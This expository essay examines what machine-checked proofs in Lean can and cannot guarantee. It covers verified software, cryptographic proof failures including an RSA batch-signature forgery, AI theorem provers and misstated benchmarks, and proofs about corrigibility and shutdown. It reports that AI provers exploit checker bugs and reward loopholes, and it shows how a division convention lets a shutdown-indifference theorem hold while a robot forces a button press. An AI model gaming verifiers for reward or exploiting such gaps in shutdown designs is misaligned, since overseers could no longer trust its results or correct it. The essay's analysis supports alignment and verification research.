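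If the designers of the ward machine wrote their theorem in Lean, the kernel would reject a proof that averaged 10 and −90 without weighting them. It would still accept a proof that a machine with no drugs is "safe", because that follows from the designers' definition.

A proof checker exposes a missing condition only if the formal setup allows that condition to fail, so whether it exposes the assumption about the nurse depends on how the designers model her. If they score a wrong order as zero whenever the machine pages her, the proof goes through without mentioning her reliability. If they include a variable m for the share of wrong orders she misses, paging is worth 9(1 − p) − 90pm. At p = 1/91, paging is then optimal only if m is 0, so the designers can't complete the proof without stating that condition.

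Lean also has conventions that differ from ordinary usage, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes several. Dividing by zero gives 0, and in the natural numbers, which have no negatives, 2 − 3 is also 0. The claim that (a − b) + b = a is therefore false for natural numbers in Lean, since a = 2 and b = 3 give 3. Another hazard is a vacuous statement, whose assumptions contradict one another. No case meets them, so any conclusion follows and Lean accepts the proof.

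### Verified software

To verify a program, engineers write a specification, which states formally what the program must do, and prove that the program meets it. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three programs with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several computers. The researchers read the code, tested the programs and found 16 faults:

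| Where the fault lay | Faults |
|---|---|
| The verified protocols that keep the copies consistent | 0 |
| The specification | 2 |
| The verification tools | 3 |
| The layer connecting the verified code to the network and disk | 11 |

Most faults in the connecting layer came from false assumptions about the program's surroundings. Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a type of connection that can lose or duplicate messages. When researchers duplicated one message, a user saw the reply to a request without the request itself. Verdi crashed when one computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, because a function generated from verified code ran out of memory, and the proof didn't cover memory use.

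The faults in the specifications did no immediate harm, but they would have let a broken program pass. IronFleet contained code to stop it from carrying out a repeated request twice. The researchers disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification because the specification didn't require the protection. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that the property they had proved, as they understood it, didn't include this protection. In Chapar, a test meant to detect inconsistent data repeated a condition that the program had just checked, so the test could never fail.

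More than eight months of searching revealed no faults in the protocols, whereas even mature unverified systems have many. However, the sample included only three programs, all research prototypes.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a processor. Their tool, Csmith, generated random programs, and they looked for cases where different compilers' translations of the same program gave different results. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

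One of these was CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof. Its faults lay outside the proof or in the proof's model of the machine:

- Six bugs that produced wrong code were in the front end, which the developers hadn't verified.
- Two more came from the formal description of a processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number. CompCert produced −44,432 for a field of 16 bits, which can't go below −32,768. The next program in the chain caught the mistake.
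- A handful of other bugs made the compiler crash.

The researchers spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, which has a machine-checked correctness proof, and found no case where its optimisation stages produced wrong code. They reported 79 bugs in GCC, a widely used compiler without such a proof, and 49 of them were in those stages.

CompCert's main developer responded by verifying more of the front end. In a comment under the blog post *Trust, But Verify*, someone who appears to be a CompCert developer says that later testing found missing cases in which the compiler stopped with an internal error. These failures are a nuisance, but they don't produce wrong code.

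### "Provable security" in cryptography

Cryptographers have mostly written and checked their proofs by hand. A typical security proof shows that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a problem believed to be hard, such as factoring large numbers. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) collects cases in which such proofs failed to ensure security.

Many of the proofs were wrong. The survey lists ten major examples, seven of them from the proceedings of two leading conferences, and dozens more. In six of the ten, at least seven years passed before anyone pointed out the error in print. Koblitz and Menezes blame pressure to publish and short reviewing deadlines. They also note that authors usually put proofs in appendices that reviewers aren't expected to read. They don't say how many proofs were sound, so the list gives no error rate, but it shows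 that experts can overlook a fallacy for years.

One of the errors was an unstated condition. In the RSA signature scheme, a signature s on a message M satisfies sᵉ = h(M), where h turns messages into numbers, e is public and all arithmetic is modulo a public number n. To check many signatures at once, a verifier multiplies them, raises the product to the power e and compares the result with the product of the h(M). Suppose e is 3 and an attacker wants to slip in a message M′ that nobody signed:

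1. The attacker multiplies one genuine signature by h(M′). This multiplies the signature side of the check by h(M′)³.
2. The attacker adds M′ to the list three times, each time with the signature 1. This multiplies the message side by h(M′)³.
3. The two sides still match, so the unsigned message passes.

The proof relied on all the messages being different, but the definition of security didn't require this. A proof checker would have exposed the gap, because the proof can't be completed without that condition.

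A machine checker would not have caught the flaw in Bluetooth pairing, because the security proof was about a different protocol from the one devices used. When two devices pair, they exchange points on a curve, each with an x and a y coordinate, and their owner compares a six-digit number on the two screens. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a proof that this procedure is secure. In 2018 Eli Biham and Lior Neumann broke it on all Bluetooth implementations by replacing the y coordinates with 0. In a quarter of attempts, both devices ended up with a key that the attacker knew. In Lindell's proof, the six-digit number depended on both coordinates, so the owner would almost certainly have noticed the change, but in the actual devices it depended only on the x coordinates.

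The dispute over what such cases imply began with *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, in which Koblitz and Menezes argued that the theorem-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to cryptography. Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, answered that people were blaming proofs for the faults of definitions. For example, one proposed definition of secure encryption required only that nobody could work out the secret key, so a scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted satisfies it. Goldreich accepted that proofs would sometimes contain mistakes, but thought this called for more care rather than less rigour, since schemes based on intuition had failed far more often.

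Goldreich's diagnosis fits an anecdote in the blog post *breaking provably secure systems* (2010). A colleague had a formula meant to say that his operating system leaked no information. The post's author proved on a blackboard that every function satisfies the formula, so proving it for the operating system would have shown nothing about leaks. But the diagnosis doesn't cover the long list of fallacious proofs. Koblitz and Menezes complain that cryptographers can't call formal proofs essential and then treat fallacies in them as unimportant.

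Koblitz and Menezes also doubt that computers will solve the problem of flawed proofs. At a 2006 conference, researchers presented an automated proof for a simple signature scheme, and it appeared to reconstruct a well-known human proof. Koblitz and Menezes found that it formalised only an intuitive argument and left out the central step, which shows how a successful forger could be used to solve the hard problem underlying the scheme.

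### AI provers and misstated problems

AI systems have since become much better at writing formal proofs. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote the main results of 50 recent papers from a leading journal in Lean, without proofs, and published them as a challenge in August 2026. By 2 October, Lean had accepted proofs of 40 of them, and one system, Axiom Prover, had produced proofs of all 40. Mathematicians had already proved these results on paper, and the organisers didn't control how much human help or computing power each team used. Even so, most alignment theorems have far shorter proofs, so writing the right statement is likely to be the harder part of checking them.

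Writing the statements proved difficult even for experts. Browning and colleagues wrote theirs by hand over ten months and reviewed each one in depth. They then had AI systems audit the results:

| Result of the AI audit | Statements |
|---|---|
| No issue of mathematical significance | 32 |
| Mistake in the Lean version | 11 |
| Assumption missing from the published paper, which made its theorem false | 7 |

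After expert review, 22% of the statements were still wrong. The gaps in the papers were mostly trivial. For instance, one theorem bounds a quantity that is always positive by a multiple of log ℓ without requiring ℓ to be at least 2, so it fails when ℓ is 1 and the bound is zero. The 50 statements were mostly among the easiest to express in Lean, so the rate for harder ones could be higher. In another collection, FormalConjectures, contributors had merged 511 corrections of misstatements into a set of 3,604 problems.

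Researchers test AI provers on collections of formal problems, and misstated problems distort the scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues used automatic tools to search five such collections and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. They found 398 defects that a machine could certify, such as counterexamples and contradictory assumptions. Some problems appear in several variants, so dividing 398 by 10,000 does not give an error rate. One problem asked about the smallest period of a sequence and required that no smaller number be a period. Zero counts as a period in Lean, so nothing could meet the requirement, and a prover could solve the problem without the intended mathematics.

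Human auditors make mistakes too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues fault a linear algebra exercise for omitting the condition that a space is finite-dimensional, which they call essential. But the exercise is also true in infinite dimensions if one accepts the axiom of choice, as mathematicians who use Lean normally do, so omitting the condition only made the statement more general.

False statements are easier to detect than weak or vacuous ones because nobody can prove them. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 unprovable problems in a popular collection of 488. It also found problems that became much easier when translated into Lean, and a prover gets full credit for solving them. An AI system can sometimes report a false statement itself. *Ax-Prover* (2025) describes a system that was given a problem about four primes whose sum had to be 17 but was stated as 190. The system noticed the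 contradiction and proved the negation of the problem instead.

*AI4SLT* (2026), which used AI agents to write a library of results in statistical learning theory, reports three false statements that survived repeated checks by the agents. The agents kept failing to find proofs and proposed ever larger changes to their approach. Each time, a person found the fault by constructing a counterexample. The paper recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and recheck the statement if a proof never gets finished.

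The software around the kernel can also fail. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, the "apply?" command could appear to succeed even though the kernel had never checked a finished proof. At least three proofs claimed for the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. The Lean developers have fixed the bug, and the Lean community has released a stricter program for judging submitted proofs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that a prover trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises its reward.

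### Checking proofs about alignment

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a Lean proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and presents it as a rigorous foundation for aligning AI. The theorem states that if an agent's preferences between lotteries meet certain conditions, the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility under some utility function. Thornley proposes training agents to violate one of these conditions, Completeness. The Lean proof makes it more certain that the conclusion follows from the conditions, but it does not show whether an AI system does or should meet them.

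Alignment papers also contain errors that a checker would catch, mostly in results that build on the famous ones:

- Lean would not accept Wängberg and colleagues' formula until they stated the condition they left out, that the human's reliability is unrelated to the stakes. They could then no longer have claimed to cover every kind of irrationality.
- The misprinted formulas in their paper and in the original off-switch paper are false, so no proof of them would pass.
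- A computer could check all six orderings in Turner and Tadepalli's example and find that the satisficer contradicts their caption.
- Lean would reject the limit on the discount rate in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, because the theorem's own condition is stricter.

Formalising a result can reveal problems before the kernel checks anything. Anyone stating the impossibility proposition from *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* in Lean would have to define "shuts down after a press" and would find nothing in the paper's model that counts as a press. Browning and colleagues found some of the missing assumptions in published papers while writing and reviewing their formal statements, before the AI audit.

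### What a checker would have flagged in the four cases

Most of the disputed assumptions lie where a checker can't reach them:

| Disputed point | What a checker would do |
|---|---|
| Most reward functions favour keeping options open, but engineers don't choose rewards at random | Accept it, because equal weighting is part of the definition of "most" |
| Trained systems may not pursue their reward | Nothing, because training isn't in the 2021 model |
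| People make mistakes about what is good for them | List rationality as a condition of the off-switch theorem |
| The machine may know something that the human doesn't | Accept the theorem, because the original game gives the machine no private information |
| Real machines may not act on proofs | Nothing, because the result is only about machines that do |

A checker would be more useful when someone applies a theorem to a particular environment. To use Corollary 6.14 in a Pac-Man game with a randomly moving ghost, Turner and colleagues would have had to supply the relabelling that turns the outcomes of dying into some of the outcomes of surviving. Ofer objected that no such relabelling exists, so the attempt would have failed there. An attempt to prove that most goals favour staying at each stop on the one-way street would have failed in the same way, though neither failure would have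 shown anything wrong with the theorems.

Software verification can catch mistakes like the one in Carey's faulty robot, whose code has a plus sign where there should be a minus. Engineers trying to prove that the code matched a correct formula for the human's reward would have found the wrong sign. But if the formula itself had the wrong sign, or the robot's prior were wrong, the proof would succeed and the robot would still ignore the human.

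The correcting term in utility indifference requires that no first action makes a press certain, a condition that could go unnoticed in Lean. If an action did make a press certain, the average E[N | no press; a] would be zero divided by zero, which Lean evaluates to 0. The correcting term would then cancel the shutdown utility, the expected value of U would also be 0, and the theorem's equation would hold without the condition.

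The kernel would accept this more general theorem, but the agent it describes could behave very differently. Suppose the bricklaying robot's normal utility measures costs, so that working normally scores −10. Under Lean's convention, an action that made a press certain would score 0, so the robot would choose it. The theorem that the robot won't sacrifice normal utility to influence the button would still hold, because 0 is more than −10. A reader would have to know how Lean defines the average to notice the problem.

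The Löbian obstacle applies to the checker itself. If Lean is consistent, it can't prove that everything it proves is true. People rely on it for other reasons, such as its design and record, and reassess those reasons when someone finds a bug. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent can't use such reasons when deciding whether to approve a successor, because it acts only on proofs.
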